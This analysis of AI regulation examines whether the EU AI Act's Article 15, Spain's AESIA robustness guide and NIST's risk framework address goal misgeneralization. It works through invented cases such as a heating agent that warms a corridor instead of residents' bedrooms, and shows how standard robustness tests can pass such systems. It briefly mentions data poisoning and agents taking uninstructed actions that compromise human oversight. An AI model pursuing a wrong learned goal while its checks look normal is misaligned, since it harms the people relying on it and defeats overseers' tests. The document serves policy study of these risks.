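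Recital 75 supports this reading because it lists unexpected situations as a source of undesirable behaviour and erroneous decisions as a result. Under the opposite reading, a provider would be answerable under Article 15 if its system broke down, but not if the system dependably sent ambulances to the wrong people. That would be a strange distinction in a law meant to ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

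### Why it might not

A defence lawyer would first point out that the drafters used the word "objectives" in Article 3(1) but left it out of Article 15, and that they accepted in Recital 12 that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The lawyer would add that Article 15(1) requires consistency only in "those respects", meaning accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the definition of performance cannot add fidelity to purpose as a fourth. The reply is that the Commission's example treats the difference between objective and purpose as harmless, but does not excuse a conflict between them. Accuracy also has to be measured against a task. For a triage system, that task can only be judging urgency, so the accuracy requirement already covers the system's purpose.

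The lawyer might then cite the intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. A provider could write that the system is for calls routed as they were at installation. Using it with the new exchange would then fall outside its intended purpose, and the ambulance service would be responsible for how it performed there. This is a weakness in the Act, because the provider writes the description used to judge its own compliance. But a provider who does not know which proxy the system has learned cannot write a narrow exclusion for it, and a broad exclusion makes the product hard to sell. Sales material also counts towards the intended purpose, so a brochure that promises reliable triage during network disruption would weaken fine print that excludes it.

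The Act regulates the system that the provider puts on the market, and the second triage system, as the ambulance service bought it, cannot sort rerouted calls by urgency. Its developers could fix this with a week of tuning, so one could argue that the system already has the "ability" and merely fails to use it, which would leave its performance in the Act's sense intact. But that argument counts an ability the system would have only after tuning.

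Recital 37 of the EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus lists the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address, and it names "unpredictable model behaviour" separately from "poor robustness or accuracy". This provides another argument that Article 15 may not cover goal misgeneralization, if a wrong goal counts as unpredictable behaviour. But the same sentence says the requirements already address unpredictable behaviour, so a provider who relied on this argument would still face the question under another article, most likely the one on risk management.

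On the whole, the argument that Article 15 covers goal misgeneralization is better once a system has failed. If a triage system's accuracy falls to 70% after a change in routing, its provider will struggle to convince a court that the drop doesn't count because the system was competently pursuing a different goal.

The defence is much stronger before anything has gone wrong, because Article 15 does not clearly require anyone to look for a wrong goal. Tamponi and colleagues divide robustness into two questions, which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand, and the Act lets the provider answer both. A conscientious provider might test the triage system with static, strong accents and missing words. The second system would appear more robust than the first on these tests, because it ignores what callers say and would pass every one, while the first would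 struggle with some.

In the robustness tests that Tamponi and colleagues describe, an evaluator takes a fully trained system with established performance under standard conditions and measures how far changes in its input move its performance from that baseline. In goal misgeneralization, the mistake is already present in the baseline, where it does no visible harm.

They doubt that standards written for all AI systems can tell providers which changes to test. When they wrote, in November 2025, the only international document on robustness that the EU had adopted was a general overview of methods for neural networks. They propose adding standards for particular fields, which would identify the relevant risks, and a repository where providers share methods and lessons. A standard for emergency calls could list the incoming line among the things to vary, which would catch the second triage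 system, but someone would have to think of that proxy first.

### When the duties apply

The European Union adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but did not change Article 15 or the definitions of performance and intended purpose. No provider can breach Article 15 before the new dates, so no court can have ruled on a breach yet.

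Under a new paragraph in Article 42, a product that meets certain conditions in the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products counts as complying with Article 15's requirements on cybersecurity, but not those on accuracy and robustness. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15. If a delivery robot counts as machinery, its maker will instead face requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, and these must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit the application of Article 15 where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

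The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 as the date the Act should take full effect, but many systems will be exempt for longer. Article 15 will not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider who sells one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which would include the triage systems if a public ambulance service runs them.

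The exemption for older systems whose design has not changed significantly is poorly suited to goal misgeneralization. An older triage system could start sending ambulances to the wrong calls after a new telephone exchange is installed, yet stay outside Article 15 because its own design is the same. The usual fix for a wrong goal is to retrain the system on different data, but the European Union did not specify in the Omnibus whether retraining is a significant change of design. If it is, a private provider who retrains an old system to fix it takes on every duty in Articles 8 to 15, while one who leaves it as it is takes on none of them.

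## Spain's guide to the robustness duty

Until a European robustness standard exists, providers can turn to national authorities for practical advice on Article 15. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), used a pilot sandbox, where companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements together, to develop a non-binding guide to robustness. AESIA revised the guide in December 2025 and planned to update it again once the EU had adopted the Digital Omnibus. The EU adopted the Omnibus in July 2026.

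In its guide, AESIA treats robustness largely as a system's ability to keep the accuracy it reached in training and testing, especially on new inputs within its domain (the range of inputs it is meant to handle). AESIA names five desirable properties: reliability, stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. One of the guide's two running examples is a system that scores employees for promotion.

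Suppose this system has learned a wrong goal. The proxy and all the figures about it here are invented. The provider trained the system on records from companies where everyone worked on site and experienced managers had correctly judged who was ready for promotion. Those people also happened to log the most hours in the building on their door badges, and the system learned to rank staff by badge hours. Then a customer lets half its employees work from home. The system still reads every file correctly, and quick tuning would get it to judge people's work, but it ranks the home workers last.

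### Six steps

AESIA's procedure closely follows a workflow in ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies. The provider first decides which properties matter, how robust the system must be and which metrics to use. The next four steps are to plan experiments, run them, analyse the results with those metrics and interpret them. In the sixth step, the provider decides whether the system is robust enough and, if it isn't, goes back to whichever step needs fixing.

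The provider in the promotion example selects every property except reachability. Its design team sets a threshold for each one and builds a separate set of validation data for each. It finds no suitable *formal method*, a mathematical proof that a property holds over a whole range of inputs, so it combines statistical tests with empirical ones, which rely on observation and expert judgement. It analyses the results with two metrics, AUC and lift. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen employee who is ready for promotion scores higher than a randomly chosen one who is not. Lift compares a shortlist with a random draw:

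lift = (share of ready employees on the shortlist) / (share of ready employees in the company)

If 20 of 100 employees are ready and a shortlist of 20 contains 16 of them, the lift is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

The first step matters most for detecting a wrong goal, because the later steps test only what the provider listed there. AESIA also lets the provider set some thresholds during development. A stricter draft international standard on statistical tests, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), would require a threshold with a documented justification before the assessment, though the organisation would still choose the value.

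### Small changes

AESIA defines reliability as consistency between a system's first estimates and later ones. The badge-hours system easily meets this definition because it always gives the same file the same score.

AESIA's definitions of stability and sensitivity overlap, but the ISO/IEC draft separates them. In the draft, a system is stable if its output does not change at all under a given disturbance of the input. Sensitivity allows the output to change, but only within set limits. AESIA's example is an AI-controlled insulin pump, which must keep its doses within the manufacturer's recommended range.

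The guide's most concrete test is for its other running example, a system that helps police detect false reports of crimes. AESIA wants to prevent single keywords from determining how the system classifies a report. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports and randomly changes 5% of the words in each, using a broad list of Spanish words. It then studies how the system responds to the altered versions.

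This test is meant to detect reliance on a proxy, but it is weak. Suppose the system has learned to call any report false if it contains the word "insurance". The test changes ten words in a 200-word report. If "insurance" occurs once, only 5% of the altered versions lose it, and if it occurs twice, about 0.2% lose both occurrences. The test could also insert the word into a true report by chance, but with a list of 10,000 words, that would happen in roughly one version in a thousand. A provider who checked which changes reversed the system's verdict would find the keyword, but one who only compared the rate of reversals with a threshold of, say, 10% would pass the system.

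The same procedure would favour the wrong promotion system over a better one. Suppose each employee's file has 200 fields and the test alters ten at random. The system that uses only badge hours would change its score in 5% of the altered files. A system that judges people's work from 20 fields would change its score, at least slightly, in about 66%. If the provider instead changes every number slightly, 42 badge hours become 43 and the badge-hours system's score barely changes. That system can therefore pass a sensitivity test perfectly, and also a stability test if the test doesn't change the badge hours. A provider who keeps revising the model until these results look good may even make it rely more on a single steady proxy.

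### Local and global robustness

*Local robustness* describes how a system behaves close to a particular input. In AESIA's example, a classifier that recognises a car in a picture should still recognise it when the picture is rotated by five degrees. Passing this test doesn't guarantee correct results on other pictures. *Global robustness* is a guarantee over every input within a specified range.

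Let *f*(*x*) be the score for a file *x*, ε the largest change in the input under consideration and δ the largest change in the score that the provider accepts. Local robustness at one file *x*<sub>0</sub> means that

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*<sub>0</sub>)| ≤ δ for every *x* within ε of *x*<sub>0</sub>

Global robustness means that the same limit holds around every file in the domain. If the promotion system gives one point per badge hour, a one-hour change moves the score by one point, whether the employee spends 5 or 50 hours in the building. With limits of one hour and one point, the system is robust both locally and globally. Yet an employee who moves most of her work home and goes from 42 badge hours to 10 loses 32 points.

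Checking a different global property, that two employees who differ only in badge hours always get the same score, would expose the wrong goal. But a provider has to suspect badge hours before it can specify that property. AESIA wants high-risk systems verified both locally and globally, but it is hard to see how the provider in its own example could comply, because a guarantee over all inputs requires a proof and this provider has found no suitable formal method. AESIA notes that such methods may not work on tables that mix several types of data, as personnel records usually do.

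The ISO/IEC draft's distinction between in-domain and out-of-distribution robustness suits the problem better. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain, such as background noise for a system that transcribes the German spoken in Germany. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns conditions outside that domain, such as Austrian German, and also familiar inputs in different proportions, as when a system designed for equal numbers of men and women is used by speakers who are 80% men. A company where half the staff work from home would count as out-of-distribution in this second sense. The draft would have the provider measure performance under expected and unexpected conditions and compare the drop with the threshold. If the provider chose home working as the unexpected condition, the badge-hours system would fail. The draft requires the provider to document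 which conditions it chose, so a customer or regulator who obtained the document could at least see if home working was missing.

### The right factors

Relevance, the fourth property, is how much different inputs affect the output. AESIA considers it essential for confirming that a system's accuracy "is supported by the correct factors". Confirming this is close to checking which goal the system learned. The correct factors for promotion are people's work and abilities, neither of which the badge-hours system uses.

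The metrics in the promotion example cannot show on their own whether a system judges people's work or relies on badge hours, because AUC and lift depend only on the order of the ranking and on who is really ready. While everyone works on site, both kinds of system may put 16 ready employees on a shortlist of 20, which gives each a lift of 4. The validation data could distinguish them. If the data for relevance included many disambiguating examples, in this case ready employees with short badge hours, the badge-hours system might put only 6 ready employees on its shortlist of 20, and its lift would fall to 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. The provider in AESIA's example builds separate data for relevance, but AESIA does not specify what the data should contain.

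AESIA suggests that either a person or an automatic comparison with validated references can check relevance. The ISO/IEC draft describes the human check, in which software estimates how strongly each part of an input influenced the output and a person judges whether the result is acceptable. Each analysis is valid for one input only, and the draft warns that generalising from it can amplify the bias of whoever interprets it. For example, a manager who learns that long hours in the building raised someone's score may take them as a sign of commitment and judge the result acceptable. AESIA also expects the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to verify that explanations point to the expected reasons. The deployer has an advantage here because it knows that half its staff have started working from home.

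An automatic check is unreliable if its reference is flawed. For the false-report system, AESIA describes a provider that lists words associated with true and false reports, counts them in a control group and constructs a function that correctly classifies every report in that group from its words. The provider then compares the system's predictions with the function's. A system that reacts to "insurance" would tend to agree with a function built on word counts, and the agreement would look like confirmation. AESIA also acknowledges that two valid models may rely on different factors, and suggests a vote as one way to resolve such discrepancies. If several models learned from the same on-site records, most of them may have learned to rely on badge hours and would outvote the one that had not.

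The most direct test is to copy an employee's file, change only the badge hours and see whether the score changes. The ISO/IEC draft provides for such pairs, each with one version under normal conditions and one under abnormal conditions. Comparing the two outputs does not require anyone to know who deserves promotion, so the test takes little work. But the draft distinguishes robustness assessment from performance analysis, and it classifies measuring performance with and without a feature, to understand that feature's effect, as performance analysis. A provider could therefore follow the draft's robustness procedure without investigating what the system relies on.

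One safeguard in AESIA's promotion example might reveal the wrong goal by accident. Because some employees may have incomplete files, the system lists everyone with less information than average for staff to review. It also produces an alternative ranking that fills the gaps with estimates based on complete files. If the customer's software records days at home as missing badge data, the home workers appear on the list and somebody may ask why. The alternative ranking would credit them with roughly the hours of their on-site colleagues, which improves their position but still does not measure the quality of their work. If the software records those days as zero hours, no data is missing, so the system raises no alert.

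### The states an agent reaches

Reachability applies to agents, which are systems that act repeatedly in an environment and respond to the results. AESIA defines it as whether such a system can reach defined states, which may be goals to achieve or failures to avoid. The ISO/IEC draft treats it as a variation on stability or sensitivity in which the test inputs form a coherent sequence of actions. A provider can measure it as the share of test runs that pass. The promotion example reasonably omits reachability because its system only produces scores.

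Reachability is the only one of the five properties that compares behaviour with an explicit goal, so the result depends on how the provider defines that goal. The CoinRun agent would do very well if the target state were the end of the level, or if it were the coin and every test level had the coin at the far right. It would fail only if the provider made the coin the target and also moved it. AESIA's annex suggests testing agents by applying disturbing forces to them, which can show whether an agent keeps its skill but not whether it has the right goal.

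Suppose the provider turns the promotion system into an agent that fills vacancies by requesting documents, inviting candidates and drafting offers. The provider defines the goal as a filled vacancy and the failure as an offer made without a manager's approval. The agent could fill every vacancy with a manager's approval and still favour candidates with long badge hours. To detect this, the provider would have to define the goal as a vacancy filled by someone who is ready for the role, and find a way to judge readiness that does not rely on the agent's own scores.

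Testing also becomes harder as agents become more flexible. ISO/IEC warns that statistical tests may miss some sequences that lead to a defined state, and that the probability of missing them is hard to estimate. The draft would limit these methods to systems whose range of outputs is small enough for a sufficient number of sequences to cover, which would probably exclude an agent that writes its own emails.

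### The draft European standard

AESIA expected prEN 18229-2, a draft from CEN and CENELEC, to become the foundational standard for assessing accuracy and robustness. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, work under that title began on 15 May 2025. The public abstract lists the planned content as terminology, concepts, general requirements, guidance and a method for adapting them to specific stakeholders, domains or applications. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, gives 6 January 2026 as the end of the comment period for its version.

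StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from a project that supports European standards work, now lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. DIN still shows the old title, but with an abstract about transparency and a draft dated January 2027. Accuracy is now covered in Part 4 and robustness in Part 5. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project, sixteen months before the first high-risk duties apply. The split matches the European Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness separately, as StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows.

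Little of the content is public. The abstract for Part 4 on StandICT.eu lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy in any sector, and no longer mentions a method for adapting them to particular uses. For Part 5, DIN gives a title and a start date. Tamponi and colleagues note that the Commission, in its request, explicitly recognises the need for a range of technical options that providers can assess in light of a system's purpose. Even a standard that covers all sectors could require paired tests like those in the ISO/IEC draft, since they need only a file, a changed copy and the system's output for each.

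## The NIST framework's "valid and reliable"

In the United States, a developer who follows NIST's voluntary framework would deal with a system that learned the wrong goal mainly under the heading "valid and reliable". NIST took its definitions for that heading from two international vocabularies, one for quality management and one for trustworthiness.

Suppose a care home buys an agent to control its heating. Its intended use is to keep the residents' bedrooms between 20 and 23 °C. The developers rewarded it only for warm bedrooms, but they trained it in homes where the bedroom doors stood open. The corridor was always as warm as the bedrooms, and the agent learned to keep the corridor warm. Then a new fire rule requires the care home to keep the doors closed. The corridor stays at 21 °C while the bedrooms often cool to 16 °C. The agent also controls a radiator in every bedroom, and quick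 tuning would get it to use them, so this is goal misgeneralization.

### Four definitions

*Validation*, which NIST takes from ISO 9000:2015, means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". For the heating agent, the evidence would be temperature records from bedrooms. If all the records came from homes with open doors, the agent would pass. Validation is an act of confirming, not a property of the system, so a system can pass with a wrong goal that the evidence doesn't reveal.

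*Reliability* is the ability "to perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. NIST says this definition comes from "the same standard" as the one for validation, but it cites a different standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, which is also its source for the other two definitions. An agent that let the bedrooms go cold one night in ten would be unreliable even if their average temperature was right. NIST describes reliability as a goal for overall correctness under expected conditions of use, over a period that can be the system's entire lifetime.

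*Accuracy* is how close observations, computations or estimates are to the true values, or to values people accept as true. The heating agent, which forecasts each room's temperature an hour ahead, is accurate if its forecasts are close to the thermometer readings an hour later. NIST wants developers to measure accuracy on realistic test sets that represent expected use. Developers may also break the results down, for instance by room.

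*Robustness*, which NIST also calls generalizability, is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including uses that nobody anticipated at first. A system is reliable if it meets its requirements under stated conditions, so an agent that kept the bedrooms warm in April but not in January could be reliable for spring use without being robust.

### Reliable at the wrong task

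In everyday speech, the heating agent is reliable because it does the same thing every hour of every day. People who design psychological tests use the word similarly. They usually describe a test as reliable but not valid when it gives consistent results but measures the wrong thing.

NIST's definition is stricter because of the words "as required". If the requirement is warm bedrooms, an agent that warms the corridor does not perform as required, however consistently it does so. When the doors are closed, then, the agent is both unreliable and unfit for its intended use. The developers could reply that reliability applies only "under given conditions" and that their documents listed open doors as one of those conditions. In that case the agent is still reliable, and the care home is using it outside the stated conditions.

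The result also depends on who sets the requirement. The care home's manager might check the bedrooms, while the developers might check the corridor, where they installed the display that staff look at. With the doors open, both places were in the right range 98% of the time. With the doors closed, the corridor is still in range 98% of the time, but the bedrooms are in range 35% of the time.

| The heating agent with the doors closed | If the requirement is warm bedrooms | If the requirement is a warm corridor |
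|---|---|---|
| Valid for its use | No | Yes |
| Reliable | No, unless the stated conditions include open doors | Yes |
| Accurate | Yes, its forecasts are still within half a degree | Yes, its forecasts are still within half a degree |
| Robust | No, performance falls by 63 percentage points | Yes, performance does not change |

Accuracy is the same in both columns because it concerns the agent's estimates, not what it does with them. The agent correctly forecasts that a bedroom will be at 16 °C and leaves the radiator there off.

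Robustness differs between the columns because NIST's definition does not specify what counts as performance. The EU AI Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, which would exclude the right-hand column. Under NIST's definition, developers who report only corridor temperatures can call the agent robust and support the claim with a true figure. The manager's better argument is that the agent is not valid, since validation refers to a specific intended use and care homes do not buy heating to warm their corridors.

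That argument depends on what the organisation wrote down beforehand. Under MAP 1.1, NIST (2023) asks organisations to document a system's intended purposes, the settings in which they will deploy it and their assumptions about it. A purpose recorded as "Keep residents' bedrooms at 20 to 23 °C" would settle the argument, while "Keep the building at a comfortable temperature" would leave room for dispute about where to measure the temperature.

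Under MANAGE 1.1, organisations determine whether a system achieves "its intended purposes and stated objectives" and whether to proceed with it. This is close to asking whether the system has the right goal. But NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes an AI system as producing outputs "for a given set of objectives", which suggests that people supply the objectives. It has nothing like the "implicit objectives" in the EU's definition. An organisation can therefore compare the agent's results with the written objectives, find that they match in every home with open doors, and never ask which objective the agent learned.

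### Harm in an unexpected setting

In NIST's account, a robust system should perform "exactly as it does under expected uses" and also minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. These two demands can conflict, as they do for the heating agent, which behaves exactly as it did when the doors were open and leaves the residents cold.

The demand to minimise harm is the most useful part of NIST's definition for catching goal misgeneralization, because it does not depend on how anyone measures performance. Developers who cite 98% for the corridor still have to explain why elderly people are sleeping at 16 °C. NIST also wants measurements to reflect that some failures cause more harm than others.

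NIST does not specify who has to find the setting unexpected. The manager knew about the closed doors because she had read the fire rule, but the developers had never considered them. Robustness covers uses that were "not initially anticipated", so it probably depends on what the developers expected. If it depended on the customer's expectations, a customer who foresaw the change would lose the protection.

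Compliance is difficult if the agent has to recognise the unexpected setting by itself, because it has no rule that treats closed doors as a reason to act differently. The developers could instead limit the outcome by having a simple thermostat take over a bedroom's radiator whenever the room falls below 18 °C. Like a limit on the triage system's inputs, this would work without anyone knowing what the agent had learned. The danger of cold bedrooms is also much easier to foresee than the possibility that the agent had learned to heat the corridor.

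NIST treats safety as a separate characteristic and covers attacks under another. Its definition of safety covers dangers that arise "under defined conditions", so developers could argue that nobody had defined a condition with closed doors. Its practical advice is broader and includes the ability to shut down or modify systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". Either deviation is enough, so the advice covers this agent, which deviates from its intended function even though staff watching the corridor display see what they expect. NIST also recommends in-domain testing, which would miss this wrong goal if the developers tested only with open doors.

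### When every reading looks normal

Two items in the framework turn these ideas into results an organisation should achieve. Under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before deployment, and document the limits of its "generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed". Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation should regularly evaluate safety risks and demonstrate that the system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits".

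MEASURE 2.5 applies to every system before anyone uses it, whether or not there is any sign of failure. The heating agent's developers could satisfy the part about limits by writing that they had trained and tested the agent only with open doors, even if they didn't know what it had learned. A manager who read this would have a reason to check the bedrooms after the fire rule changed. But developers document the conditions they notice, and they may have thought the doors were irrelevant. A general warning that performance may vary in other buildings would arguably satisfy the item too, without helping the manager.

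A careless test could make the documentation worse. If the developers closed the doors, read the corridor thermometer and found no change, they would record that the agent generalises to closed doors. The manager would then have less reason to check than if they had written nothing.

MEASURE 2.6 is more likely to depend on a trigger, such as an impossible sensor reading or a drop in the system's confidence. Neither happens in the care home. The corridor is at 21 °C, the forecasts are good, and 16 °C is an ordinary temperature for a bedroom before the heating comes on in autumn. An alarm that checked each thermometer separately would not go off, but one that checked combinations of readings might, because a warm corridor next to cold bedrooms never occurred in training.

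Whether the agent is "beyond its knowledge limits" is also open to interpretation. It can still predict every temperature correctly, so by that measure it is within them. But the limit that matters here is that its training never included a case in which heating the corridor failed to heat the bedrooms, so it had no chance to learn what to do in one. MEASURE 2.6 does not specify which kind of limit developers have to test, and they will find predictions easier to test because they can check them against a thermometer.

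The safety evaluation covers the risks that the organisation has already identified in the framework's "map" stage. It can still detect a misgeneralized goal that nobody predicted. If the organisation has listed "residents get cold" as a risk, it can measure bedroom temperatures with the doors open and closed, even if it never listed "learned to heat the corridor".

Other items call for evidence from outside the system. Under MEASURE 3.1, organisations track unanticipated risks by comparing how a system performs in use with how it was meant to perform, and under MEASURE 3.3 they collect reports of problems from users and affected communities. A resident's complaint about the cold would reveal more about the agent than its own alarms do. Under MEASURE 2.9, organisations explain the model before relying on it. An explanation showing that the corridor thermometer drives nearly every decision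 could reveal the wrong goal before the fire rule takes effect.

So an organisation could use the framework to catch the heating agent's problem if it applied the framework with the bedrooms in mind. But organisations may choose among the items, and an organisation could plausibly claim to have followed both MEASURE items if it demonstrated good results under familiar conditions, wrote a vague warning and installed an alarm for broken sensors.

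### Revisions and drafts

NIST has not replaced these definitions, but the 2023 version is still under revision, according to the agency's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's summary of that instruction does not mention validity, reliability or robustness.

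The most relevant change appeared in NIST's (2025) report on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation of chatbot applications that planned meals, planned trips or gave information about television series without spoilers. The report repeats the earlier definitions of validation and robustness, but adds *contextual robustness*, in which the circumstances include real-world contexts and users' expectations in them. It also now defines validity as the degree to which an application's output met the requirements for its intended use, but this still concerns what a system produces and not the goal behind it.

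The pilot let users help decide what counted as performance. After planning a meal, for example, testers reported whether the application's suggestions conflicted with their dietary restrictions. The equivalent for the heating agent would be asking residents whether they were warm, which would make it hard for the developers to rely on corridor temperatures.

The pilot's main result, however, combined validity and reliability into one risk score for each application, from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST combined results from fixed prompts, from testers who tried to make the application break its rules, and from ordinary use. The meal planner scored 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80 on these, and its overall score was the highest of the three, 6.30. A combined score cannot show whether an application fails erratically or consistently does the wrong thing, though the detailed answers behind it might.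 The choice of test also matters. The travel planner scored 0.72 on fixed prompts but 2.36 in ordinary use, so a developer who used only the prompts would have seen much less risk.

NIST has also been working to define the terms used in testing. In July 2025, it published an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which was to begin with clear definitions of key terms. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST announced on 7 August, presents a draft four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The agency invited comments until 6 October on how to define validation and the related terms. This method would suit the care home if it wrote the objectives itself, but a developer could still design an assessment around the corridor.

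Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, applies "validity" to evaluations, where it means roughly whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test could be a valid measure of how steadily an agent holds a temperature, and the heating agent would score very well on it even though the bedrooms stayed cold. NIST's draft of 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, which usually means how much AI improves what people can do.

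Guidance on incidents has introduced labels outside "valid and reliable". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harms due to "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a trade press report, says NIST is considering covering such harms in a separate part of its incident-response guide. An agent that could no longer control the radiators would be malfunctioning, while one that skilfully heats an empty corridor fits "unintended actions" better. This is close to the distinction between lost skill and a wrong goal, but it appears in guidance on responding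 to incidents rather than in the definitions developers use to test a system before release.

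## One word, three problems

"Robustness" can mean resistance to an attacker, steady performance when conditions change, or keeping to the intended goal. The main policy texts differ on whether the term covers resistance to attacks, and none of them mentions learned goals.

Suppose a company sells a camera that watches a swimming pool and sounds an alarm when a swimmer is in trouble. If a teenager deliberately wears trunks with a printed pattern that makes the camera lose track of him, that is a failure of adversarial robustness. If low evening sun turns the water white and the camera mistakes swimmers for reflections, that is a failure of natural robustness. Then a hotel installs the camera at a pool with no lifeguard. In the training footage, a lifeguard always stood up when a swimmer was in trouble, and the camera had learned to sound the alarm when a lifeguard stood up. At the hotel,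 it tracks every swimmer correctly but doesn't sound the alarm when one of them is drowning. Quick tuning would have made it respond to the swimmers, so this is goal misgeneralization, or a failure of objective robustness.

Engineers measure resistance to glare and resistance to attack differently. Let ℓ(*x*) be 1 if the camera judges an image *x* wrongly and 0 if it judges it correctly. Then

natural error = average of ℓ(*x*) over images from the new conditions

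adversarial error = average of the largest ℓ(*x′*) that an attacker can cause by changing each *x* to some *x′* within a limit ε

If glare fools the camera in one image in a thousand, its natural error is 0.1%, and the camera will probably correct the mistake with the next image. But if an attacker with a mirror can make any image fool the camera, its adversarial error is 100%. We can't conclude from either figure alone that the camera has learned a wrong goal.

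### From ethics guidelines to Article 15

The EU first used "robustness" broadly. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by independent experts in 2019, list "technical robustness and safety" as one of seven requirements. To meet it, a system must be resilient, secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and have a fallback plan. The requirement thus covers both protection from attackers and reliability in ordinary use.

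The Commission kept them together in its 2020 White Paper, which invited comments on a possible AI law. Under robustness and accuracy, it wanted systems to behave reliably as intended, which comes close to objective robustness. But the detailed requirements it considered were narrower, covering accuracy throughout a system's life, reproducible results, error handling, and resistance to both open attacks and subtler manipulation of data. The pool camera could have met all of these requirements at the pools where its developers tested it.

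The White Paper also explains why the Commission might not have looked for a wrong goal. When describing how AI works, the Commission assumed that humans choose and program a system's goals. It considered making developers record what a model is supposed to optimise, but the pool camera's developer would correctly record that it should detect swimmers in trouble, even if the camera had learned a different goal.

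The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act moved attacks from robustness to cybersecurity, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck show in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The final Act keeps this division, with errors and faults in Article 15(4) and attacks in Article 15(5). Its *Recital 75* likewise explains the robustness duty without mentioning attackers.

The older meaning survives in Recital 27, which lists the ethical principles behind the Act. Its principle of technical robustness and safety covers both coping with problems and resisting third parties who try to alter a system for unlawful use. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act makes some of these principles binding for high-risk systems. Article 15 sets the duties, so the combined meaning in Recital 27 has little legal effect. It can still confuse people. For instance, a manager might read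 Recital 27, ask for "robustness" and get a team that works only on attacks.

### Accidents and attacks

The EU separates robustness from cybersecurity by the cause of the problem. Nolte and colleagues explain that robustness deals with unintentional causes and cybersecurity with intentional ones. These correspond to what machine-learning researchers call natural and adversarial robustness.

This division makes sense for the sun and the teenager. A filter on the lens may solve the sun problem for good, because sunlight doesn't change in response to the fix. But someone trying to fool the camera can switch to another pattern when the old one stops working, so the company has to keep watching for new tricks.

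The division works less well when the same fault can arise with or without an attack. Suppose a competitor had secretly deleted every training clip in which a swimmer got into trouble while the lifeguard stayed seated. This would be *data poisoning*, an attack through the training data, and would fall under cybersecurity. If the clips were missing only because the lifeguards at the filmed pools were attentive, there would be no attack, and the fault could fall only under robustness. Yet in both cases the camera would have been trained on the same footage and would stay silent at the hotel, and the same new clips would fix it.

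A learned wrong goal falls under robustness by elimination, since nobody intended it. It usually involves no attacker, and it isn't an ordinary malfunction, because no part of the camera is broken. The drafters evidently didn't have such a case in mind when they wrote either half of the division.

### Other definitions

NIST makes a similar division. It places robustness under "valid and reliable", and manipulated inputs, data poisoning and model theft under "secure and resilient". But the word "resilient" makes the boundary less clear. In the EU AI Act, both robustness and cybersecurity require resilience. NIST groups resilience with security, yet its definition includes withstanding unexpected changes in a system's environment or use. A pool without a lifeguard is such a change, so the camera's failure at the hotel could come under either heading.

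NIST also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. The pool camera returns to normal when the teenager gets out of the water or the sun sets. At the hotel it has no correct function to return to, because it never learned to respond to swimmers.

NIST uses the ISO/IEC definition of robustness, which refers to a "variety of circumstances". That wording doesn't exclude attacks, since an attack is also a circumstance, but NIST narrows the definition by dealing with attacks elsewhere.

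The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a single principle for robustness, security and safety, which covers normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. When the OECD revised its principles in 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The addition applies whatever the cause, so it would cover the hotel camera, but only after somebody noticed that the alarm never sounded.

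The table shows the heading under which each text deals with each problem.

| Text | Ordinary changes in conditions | Attacks | A wrong learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert guidelines, 2019 | Robustness and safety | Robustness and safety | Not mentioned |
| White Paper, 2020 | Robustness and accuracy | Robustness and accuracy | Suggested by the general aim, but missing from the detailed requirements |
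| Proposal for the AI Act, 2021 | Robustness | Cybersecurity | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 15 and Recital 75 | Robustness | Cybersecurity | Not mentioned, but arguably covered through the intended purpose |
| AI Act, Recital 27 | Robustness and safety | Robustness and safety | Not mentioned |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Robustness, and partly resilience | Security and resilience | Not mentioned, but arguably covered by the aim of minimising harm in unexpected settings |
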